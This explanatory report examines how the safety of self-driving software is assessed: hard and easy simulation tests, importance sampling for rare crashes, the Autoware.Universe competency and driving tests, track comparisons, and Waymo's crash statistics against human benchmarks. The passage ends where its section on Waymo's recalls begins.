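The Carla autopilot's failure is harder to attribute to a slow reaction, because the autopilot chose a different acceleration. The vehicle began at 5.0 m/s, 11.05 metres from a yield-sign crossing, with the approaching car 27.6 metres away and the stationary car 12.6 metres beyond the crossing. The vehicle accelerated, crossed safely and stopped in time. In that run, after the first 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the approaching car was 20.75 metres away. In a new test started from exactly that point, the vehicle accelerated less strongly and collided with the approaching car.

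### What testers lose

A rational and determinate autopilot would need much less testing. The researchers tried 163 combinations of the two distances, five times each, just for InterFuser's merge from 4 m/s. If the autopilot had been rational, a few tests near the boundary would have covered all the easier cases. If it had also been determinate, testers could have started each manoeuvre from the greatest distance at which it begins and skipped the later starting points.

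Without these properties, passing the worst case puts no upper limit on failures in other cases. A pass is still some evidence that the software can handle easier cases, since the autopilots in the table passed most of the easier tests. But a failure rate of a few per cent in those cases is far above the requirement Li and colleagues have in mind, about one failure in 100 million hours.

Testing at closer intervals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers moved the stationary car in steps of 40 metres. If they had used steps of 80 metres, starting at 80, they would have skipped 440 metres and missed Transfuser's collisions there. There could be other narrow ranges of distance where the software fails between the distances they tested.

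Testers can also use the order of difficulty for an inexpensive check. They can repeat a test that the vehicle has passed, but with more room for the vehicle, and see whether it still passes. They only need to know that the new test is easier, not exactly where tests become impossible to pass. A failure shows that worst-case results for this software need more supporting evidence, but no number of passes can prove that the software is rational.

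### How far the results apply

The experiments tested research autopilots in simulators, and the end-to-end ones had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h). Li and colleagues note that low speeds can hide faults that would appear at higher speeds. Commercial developers have far more driving data and engineers, and their software may behave much more consistently. The experiments give no estimate of how often a robotaxi would fail an easy test after passing a hard one.

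A few clear counterexamples are enough to show that software can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. Transfuser collided repeatedly, and the Carla autopilot crashed, with only two other cars involved, in a kind of situation that every city vehicle meets daily. A developer who wants to generalise from worst-case tests therefore needs evidence that its own software is regular enough. Results from commercial vehicles could settle whether this is true of those vehicles.

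The same four researchers designed the method and ran the tests, so the eight sets of results are not independent confirmations. In 2024 Li and colleagues had assumed rationality to identify the critical tests, and they then found autopilots that violated that assumption. They also cite other researchers' tests, published in 2018 and 2019, as evidence of the same problem. Simulation can reproduce sensors imperfectly, which may have contributed to some failures. Autoware, at least, has since driven on a physical track at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, but in a different set of tests.

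### Designing for testability

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should build both properties into the software from the start. For determinacy, they propose using one fixed rule to compute each step from the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The vehicle would then do the same thing in a given state, however it got there. This is normal practice in control engineering, and they consider it sufficient for simple braking and acceleration.

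Testing becomes harder when the software needs memory. A vehicle that saw a child walk behind a parked van should drive differently from one that arrives a moment later and sees only the van. Developers can treat the memory as part of the current state, but testers must then recreate it whenever they start a test partway through a scenario.

Rationality is even more difficult. The researchers think it is possible, at least in theory, in traditionally designed software, but they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end system. Adding a layer of conventional software is evidently not enough. InterFuser has a safety module that adjusts the car's speed according to nearby vehicles and their possible movements, but it still failed easier tests in two of the four manoeuvres.

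If an autopilot had both properties, and its braking and acceleration varied regularly with speed, testers could divide the range of starting speeds into intervals and test only the ends of each one. They could also calculate what share of the solvable tests this covered, and narrower intervals would raise that share. The calculation would apply only to merges and crossings with one approaching car and one stationary car.

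Software that has been tested in hard situations still needs tests in easy ones. Li and colleagues compared their critical tests with the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that sends autopilots along simulated routes through mixed traffic. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions on the Leaderboard, but all three had some in the critical tests. The Leaderboard also recorded vehicles running red lights, which the critical tests had missed. The researchers recommend testing both average and extreme situations.

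## Estimating rare crashes with simulation and test tracks

Testing driving software in dangerous situations can show that it fails, but estimating its crash rate requires traffic in which those situations arise as often as they do on real roads. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so nearly all the computing time in a realistic simulation of their traffic goes to uneventful driving.

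To estimate how often rare crashes happen, researchers make dangerous manoeuvres by other road users more frequent in tests than on real roads, then weight each result to correct for the change. This technique, called importance sampling, can reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but it can't correct for anything missing from the simulation.

### Raising the odds and correcting for it

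Suppose another driver runs a red light at 3 in every million junctions an automated vehicle crosses. Testers would have to simulate 100 million crossings to see 300 such drivers. If they raise the probability to 3 in 100, they need only 10,000 crossings. Each of those 300 encounters then counts as one ten-thousandth of an encounter, because the testers made it 10,000 times more likely.

The general formula is

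P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × C(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, and C is 1 if a test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of the test's sequence of events in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. If the vehicle crashes into 60 of the 300 red-light runners, the estimate is 60 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 6 crashes in 10 million crossings. When a test contains several altered manoeuvres, their weights multiply.

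The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many repetitions. A single set of tests can still mislead if the software fails where nobody expected it to. Suppose the vehicle also crashes once in a million crossings because it misreads a road marking, with no red-light runner involved. A set of 10,000 crossings has a 1% chance of including such a crash. Otherwise, testers will estimate 6 crashes in 10 million crossings when the true figure is 16. If one does occur, its weight of about 1 raises the estimate to roughly 1,000 in 10 million.

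The time saved therefore depends on guessing roughly which situations are dangerous. This is a weakness when testing driving software, because autopilots such as Transfuser have crashed in tests that looked easy.

### From single manoeuvres to whole traffic streams

Researchers first used importance sampling for short scenarios with few vehicles, such as a cut-in lasting a few seconds. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) extended it to continuous traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They altered only the most threatening vehicle, and only at moments when a crash was possible. Altering every vehicle at every moment would have made each test's weight a product of thousands of ratios, and a handful of tests would have dominated the average.

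To find that vehicle, they calculated the criticality of each manoeuvre open to each nearby driver:

criticality = chance that a driver would do it × chance that it would cause a crash

The researchers took the first number from recordings of human driving in Michigan. The second depends on how the automated vehicle will react, which testers can't know in advance, so the researchers predicted it with standard models of driver behaviour. Because those predictions can be wrong, the threatening vehicle sometimes still chooses its manoeuvre as a normal driver would. If it does so half the time, no altered moment can have a weight above 2.

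In simulated motorway driving, nearby vehicles made more than 350 manoeuvres per mile, and the researchers changed about six of them. They tested two simple driving models and got the same crash rates as in unaltered traffic, with about 500 times fewer tests for one and 6,000 times fewer for the other.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when another vehicle should do something dangerous. On a two-lane motorway, the test vehicle crashed in 0.32% of the 400-metre tests altered in this way, compared with 1.58 in 10 million ordinary ones. The researchers weighted the crashes in the altered tests to correct for the added danger, so that each counted on average as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash, and the two estimates then agreed. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, they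 needed 190 million ordinary tests (76 million kilometres) but only 91,000 altered ones (36,000 kilometres).

One version of the training produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. The researchers could detect the underestimate because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests. A developer with a slower simulator that reproduces cameras and other sensors probably could not run enough tests to make the same check.

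### A driving exam for Autoware

In October 2026, a University of Michigan group that included several of the same researchers posted a two-part assessment based on these methods. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the procedure, and Part II gives the results for Autoware.Universe, a version of Autoware. The group first published the headline figures in May 2025, in the first version of the study. Testers don't need access to the vehicle's code, so an outside body could run the assessment.

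The competency test resembles a human driving exam and covers 14 skills. For cut-ins, the researchers used 11,701 real examples from a public dataset to judge how much braking human drivers can manage. They left out cases that require little or no braking and cases that no driver in the data could have handled. They spread the tests over low, medium and high risk, most densely at high risk. The software attempted each case three times and failed the skill if it had a single collision.

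Autoware.Universe passed six skills: responding to cut-ins, following another car, responding to a vehicle that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
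| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle that merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

Some of the failures were basic. In one case from the 2025 version, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which the researchers considered manageable and low-risk. The vehicle braked late, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian.

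The software also passed six skills in the 2025 version, but not the same six. It failed cut-ins and passed left turns and roundabout merges. The researchers had changed the number of test cases for cut-ins and left turns, which may explain those differences. The results for roundabout merges show that a pass is less reliable than it looks. That skill had 40 cases both times, but the software had no collisions in the 2025 version and crashed in 7% of runs in the later one.

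The researchers chose enough cases to have 95% confidence in a pass, assuming that software that passes one case will usually pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, which would be wrong for software as irregular as Transfuser.

### One crash every 330 miles

The driving test, the second half of the assessment, estimates a crash rate. The vehicle drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site. The site has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other traffic differs on every lap. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while, which is enough to produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts at roundabouts.

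The researchers adjusted these chances until each type of crash was about as common as in real crash records. With only simulated human drivers on the road, the simulation then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. They next used importance sampling to make the dangerous behaviour more frequent and ran about 3,500 laps with Autoware.Universe. Its estimated crash rate was 0.003 per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

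The match between 2.93 and 3.00 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tuned the simulator to reproduce real crash statistics. They had no local data to check the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waiting times. The match also involves only human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated vehicle that stops in the middle of a junction.

The crash rate also excludes perception errors, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of every road user instead of simulating cameras and other sensors. Modest errors in the simulated traffic couldn't explain a thousandfold difference, but they could determine whether a vehicle about as safe as a human driver appears safer or less safe than one. Autoware.Universe is research software, so the result doesn't indicate how safe commercial robotaxis are.

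The driving test also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. At a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into the vehicle's path as it entered. The software planned a new route around the car, hit an internal error and left the vehicle stuck. The error occurred only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a tester with a fixed list of roundabout scenarios could easily have missed it. The researchers reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

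The tests also showed that Autoware didn't yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. It reacted only once the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes at roundabouts. In another case, the vehicle stopped in a junction on a green light because the software expected a car facing a red light to keep going. The software ignored traffic lights when predicting other vehicles' movements. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, which the test found without using any knowledge of the code.

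### Real cars on the track

Liu and colleagues, who developed the assessment, also tried both tests with real cars at Mcity. For the competency test, they used a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. A dummy car and a dummy child moved on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

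The commercial car passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning car and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware.Universe had failed tests of both skills in simulation. The ten passes show that the procedure works with a commercial car, but they are weak evidence that the car is safe. Even if the cases were a random sample, a car that failed 26% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all ten.

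The driving test needs far more traffic than robotic platforms can provide, so the researchers put Autoware.Universe in a real Lincoln and let it drive alone on the track among virtual cars. The Lincoln crashed into virtual cars in several ways, much as the simulated vehicle had. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light from the side while the Lincoln had a green. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit the car.

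This set-up uses real brakes, steering and tyres, but the software again received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of having to detect them. The track's equipment can also insert virtual cars into the camera images, which would make it possible to test perception.

### What the simulated world leaves out

Every fault the driving test revealed came from a combination of things the researchers had put into the simulator, such as roundabouts, traffic lights and inattentive drivers. The test can find unknown software failures, but only in situations that the simulator can produce. Its dangerous events begin when a driver overlooks another road user, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. It doesn't include a police officer waving traffic through a red light, for example, so more laps won't test how the vehicle responds to one.

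Importance sampling can't account for events that the simulator can't produce, because their probability in the simulation is zero. Suppose a vehicle meets an officer's hand signals once every 100,000 miles and crashes one time in ten. That adds one crash per million miles, a third of the human crash rate. If the simulator doesn't include hand signals, its estimate will miss all of these crashes.

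Running more laps would narrow the estimate's margin of error, which covers only random variation between laps. The estimate would look more certain but would still omit the same crashes.

### How closely a simulator matches the road

Even for events that a simulator includes, testers need to know whether the vehicle fails about as often as on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check called risk estimation fidelity. Testers estimate the probability of failure per scenario twice, from road data and from simulation. The simulator passes if

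Pr(|θₛ − θᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

where θₛ is the estimate from simulation, θᵣ is the estimate from the road, ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

In an invented example, a near miss counts as a failure. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the true difference between the two rates is below 2 percentage points. The measured difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88 points. The testers can therefore be only 83% confident that the true difference is below 2 points, so the simulator fails their test.

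Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 yields 102 near misses and raises the confidence only to 91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small road sample, which more simulation can't improve. The testers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, just enough to reach 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator. The check allowed the simulated and road rates to differ by 2 percentage points, so the rate on the road could still be about 1% or nearly 5%. They note that testers would need further evidence of the simulator's accuracy before using such a result to assess the vehicle.

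The check works much worse for crashes than for near misses. If the vehicle crashes in one scenario out of a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no crash, and a simulator in which crashes are impossible would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that a failed check is informative, but a pass needs support from evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

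They also warn that a simulator can match the failure rate on the road but produce different failures. For example, too many simulated near misses in rain could offset too few at dusk. Missing a real hazard is the more serious error because it can kill someone, while simulating a failure that never happens on the road wastes a developer's time.

### The same test in a simulator and on a track

A track allows a more direct comparison with simulation, because testers can stage the same scenario in both. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with Apollo and a digital copy of a Californian test track in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The vehicle turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the vehicle and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

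They simulated 1,294 versions, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. The two versions that were unsafe in simulation produced 5 unsafe runs out of 8 on the track, including one collision. The five safe versions produced 14 safe runs out of 15. In the other run, the minimum distance was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Simulation was a good way of choosing which tests to stage, but it didn't reliably predict how each run would end.

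Track runs of the same version also differed from one another. In one version, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Possible causes include GPS errors, differences between real and simulated sensor data, and imprecise timing of the dummy, which somebody had to start by hand. When the researchers simulated four of the track runs again with the recorded timings, the vehicle's path and timing still differed noticeably from those on the track.

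The collision probably happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Liu and colleagues' driving test would not include such a failure because it gave the software exact positions.

These results come from 23 runs of one scenario with software from 2019, and simulators have improved since. Many more runs would take a lot of staff time, though, because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

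### Generating rare events

Testers can also use software to generate crashes they have never recorded. Most such tools search for situations in which the vehicle fails but don't estimate how often it fails. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), only one of the nine available tools reviewed could estimate the probability of failures.

Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, compared 1,049 simulated collisions from one such search with 282 real collisions of automated vehicles in California. The two sets differed considerably:

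| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 49% | 5% |
| Rear-end collision | 41% | 63% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 0% | 3% |

The simulated set contains so much rain because its creators used sunny and rainy weather about equally. They included no cyclists or animals, and the simulator had no snow or roadworks. Its physics was also imperfect, so a vehicle could fly into the air after a collision.

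The real figures are an imperfect benchmark because they depend on where and when companies chose to test. Even so, the simulated set can't be used to estimate a crash rate. It may be useful for finding faults, because a simulated crash in rain can be realistic even if the set has an unrealistic share of rain.

Newer generative models could add events that nobody has programmed. Nuro, for example, has generated a driving scene from a written description. Liu and colleagues propose adding world models, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, to their driving test. These neural networks learn from recordings how scenes develop, so they might be able to generate an officer directing traffic by hand. None of the crashes behind Autoware.Universe's rate of 0.003 per mile came from such a model, and Liu and colleagues still consider it a major challenge to simulate human driving realistically over long periods.

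If a vehicle ignores a computer-generated police officer directing traffic, its developers have found a fault they can fix. To include that fault in an estimated crash rate, they would still need road data on how often vehicles meet real officers directing traffic.

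## What fleet crash records show

Robotaxis in service encounter whatever happens on the road, including floods and police officers' hand signals, so their crash records can include failures in situations that no test represented. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, all in five American metropolitan areas.

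### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo calculates that its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common (about 183 instead of 1,024), as were crashes in which an airbag deployed (80 instead of 437). Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who caused them.

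Three is a small count, so chance could have affected it considerably. The long-run average over this distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. But even if five more crashes proved serious, the total would be 8 instead of 58, a reduction of 86%.

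### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets.

A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so the human rate it is compared with should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure by mistake would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

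Waymo then raises the human injury-crash rate to correct for under-reporting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't apply a correction to the human rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries.

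The last adjustment is for location. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much its own vehicles drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
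| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Most of the difference between 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco therefore comes from the benchmark, and an error in it would change the result considerably.

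The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025. A Waymo had stopped in the right lane of a freeway, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records omit untouched vehicles for human drivers too, but a vehicle that often stops in unusual places may cause more crashes of this kind than a human driver does.

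### Evidence from outside the company

One objection is that Waymo's own researchers developed the comparison. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report these crashes and that it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. It also follows the recommended practices for such comparisons in the RAVE checklist, which researchers from both Waymo and IIHS helped write.

IIHS has also done its own study with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that operators had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They kept the 159 for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. This removed minor scrapes that human drivers rarely report, so the researchers didn't need to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

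Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about level, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco benchmark covered a wide region including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. The researchers did not weight the benchmark by location, which may explain part of the gap between their result and Waymo's. Their 35% figure also covers crashes of all severities, and the San Francisco reduction for injury crashes alone was about 76%.

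Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for speed. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. If Waymo's vehicles drive more on slow streets, some of the reduction in injuries may come from the streets rather than the software. In addition, 48% of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury count because there was nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is as large as its reduction in injuries.

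Using insurance claims avoids having to decide which crashes to count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a claims study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 75 and 25, so Waymo had 88% and 92% fewer. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

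Driverless vehicles also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless vehicles' crashes with a national sample of police-reported human ones. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include operators that don't publish any, although Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind.

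A smaller share doesn't by itself mean a lower rate, since other types of crash might be more common. But the rate of single-vehicle crashes is lower too. Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer per mile, and Waymo reports 97% fewer with injuries.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where Waymo's driving may have contributed, the Waymo had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

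Such reviews depend on descriptions written by the operators. Jang found that a language model reading these descriptions tended to adopt the operator's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model identified only 7 of these crashes from the text. A human reader might do better but could also underestimate the automated vehicle's part in a crash.

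This evidence can't be used to calculate a crash rate for any operator except Waymo. American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo provides its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS had to get that number from Waymo itself. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

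Streetsblog NYC (2026) also objects that cities with Waymos have not become noticeably safer. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove only 6.5 million miles in Phoenix in 2023, about 0.03% of the miles people drove there off the freeways and far too little to affect the city's total. Waymo's share of driving in San Francisco has since grown, but a citywide total also depends on other changes, including whether robotaxi trips replace other car trips or add to them.

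### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than with human drivers. But that figure applies only if nobody dies during those miles, and at least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos.

The first of the two fatal crashes was in San Francisco in January 2025 and involved an empty vehicle, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robotaxi incidents. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and later died. With two deaths, the distance needed to support Kalra and Paddock's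 claim rises to about 578 million miles.

Their benchmark also covers the whole country, including freeways. Data from Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. In Waymo's four areas at the time, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

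If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were the same as the human rate, it would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The evidence therefore suggests a lower rate but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. If there were a third fatal crash, the comparable figure would be the 15% chance of three or fewer. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

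### New software and a new city

Waymo's totals combine miles driven by many software versions. Waymo argues that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse for each one, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly.

At this size, the fleet can reveal some problems with a new version within weeks. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026. Human drivers would have about 27 airbag crashes over that distance, while Waymo averages about five, so an update that made its vehicles as crash-prone as human drivers would soon be noticeable. Fatal crashes are far too rare for this check, since even human drivers would average only 0.4 a month at this mileage.

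Miles driven on older software are still some evidence of how well a developer builds and checks its software. Teoh and colleagues note that in earlier studies, Google's test cars had a crash rate 64% lower than human drivers, and Waymo's early driverless service had one 55% lower. Several generations of software have outperformed human drivers, which makes it more likely that the next one will too, although a bad update is still possible.

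Waymo's record in Atlanta is some evidence that performance can carry over to a new place. Waymo (2026) reports that over its first 5.4 million miles there, its vehicles had 94% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had, or roughly one instead of 16. By June the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles there, with about two airbag crashes instead of 24. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes in the first 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.2 over that distance, with a 30% chance of having none.

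Atlanta was new to the service, but it has the same traffic laws as much of the country and, like Waymo's other four areas, little snow. Success there is little evidence of how the vehicles would perform in a snowy city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service because its vehicles had trouble with floods.

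### How much old miles count in new conditions

An insurer has to put a number on this uncertainty when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Actuaries use a method called credibility theory, which combines a city's own record with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = m / (m + K)

Here Z is the weight given to the city's own record, m is the number of miles driven there, and K is larger when the cities' true rates are similar or their crash counts are erratic. Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes reported between June 2025 and April 2026. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles. The rates are much higher than injury-crash rates because they include minor collisions, and the mileages are estimates.

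| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate per million miles | Weight Z | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half the estimate only after 56 million miles of driving there. By the same formula, 5.4 million miles in a city like Atlanta would count for about 9%. The rest comes from the average, which is a reasonable guide only if the new city resembles the others.

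Jang trained a neural network on road layouts, population, land use and human crash records to judge how closely cities resemble each other. In its ranking, Boston and Miami most resemble San Francisco, and Denver most resembles Austin. A statistical model then predicted the crash rate in each new city before Waymo had driven there. The 95% interval was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami, where the upper end was more than 200 times the lower.

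The middle estimates of around one crash per million miles look too low, since all four existing cities had rates of at least 2.9. The formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, although in the model the version involved in about 99% of the crashes raises the rate roughly sixfold. The width of the intervals is more informative, because it shows that over 100 million miles elsewhere can leave the rate in a new city very uncertain.

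Jang also tested how well the method predicts the rate in a real city by leaving out each of the four cities in turn. Models that allowed for differences between cities did much better than one that applied a single rate everywhere. But using the learned measure of similarity between cities did no better than treating them as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that it would take data from about twelve cities to show reliably that the learned measure beats a simpler one.

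The learned measure also relies partly on where human drivers crash, so it may miss places that are difficult only for an ADS. Jang gives construction zones and emergency vehicles as possible examples.

### A low average with repeated failures

Waymo's vehicles are designed to obey speed limits, and their software can't be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Avoiding these common human failings can greatly reduce the average crash rate, even if the software repeatedly fails in some situation that most people would handle.

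Suppose Waymo's cars come to a dangerously flooded road once every million miles, drive into it every time, and injure somebody one time in 20. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its cars would drive into floodwater about four times a week. Yet this would add only 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would rise to 0.72, assuming it doesn't already include such crashes, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

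In a city where such floods are ten times as common, the same fault in the same software would add 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would fall to 69% if everything else stayed the same.

Many failures never enter the crash record. A Waymo that drives into shallow water and gets stuck may hit nothing and injure nobody, as may one that illegally passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

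## Incidents in situations that testing had not settled

Failures that hurt nobody can still come to light through videos, traffic citations and safety recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the repair, and what the company knew and when. The owner of a recalled robotaxi usually updates the software or narrows the conditions in which the fleet may drive, and seldom sends the vehicle to a workshop. The report gives the company's own explanation of the fault. Other accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles.

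Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls over how its vehicles handled school buses, floods, freeway roadworks, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. For each problem, it matters whether the situation was inside the ODD, whether developers could have foreseen it, what they changed, and whether the change worked.

### School buses

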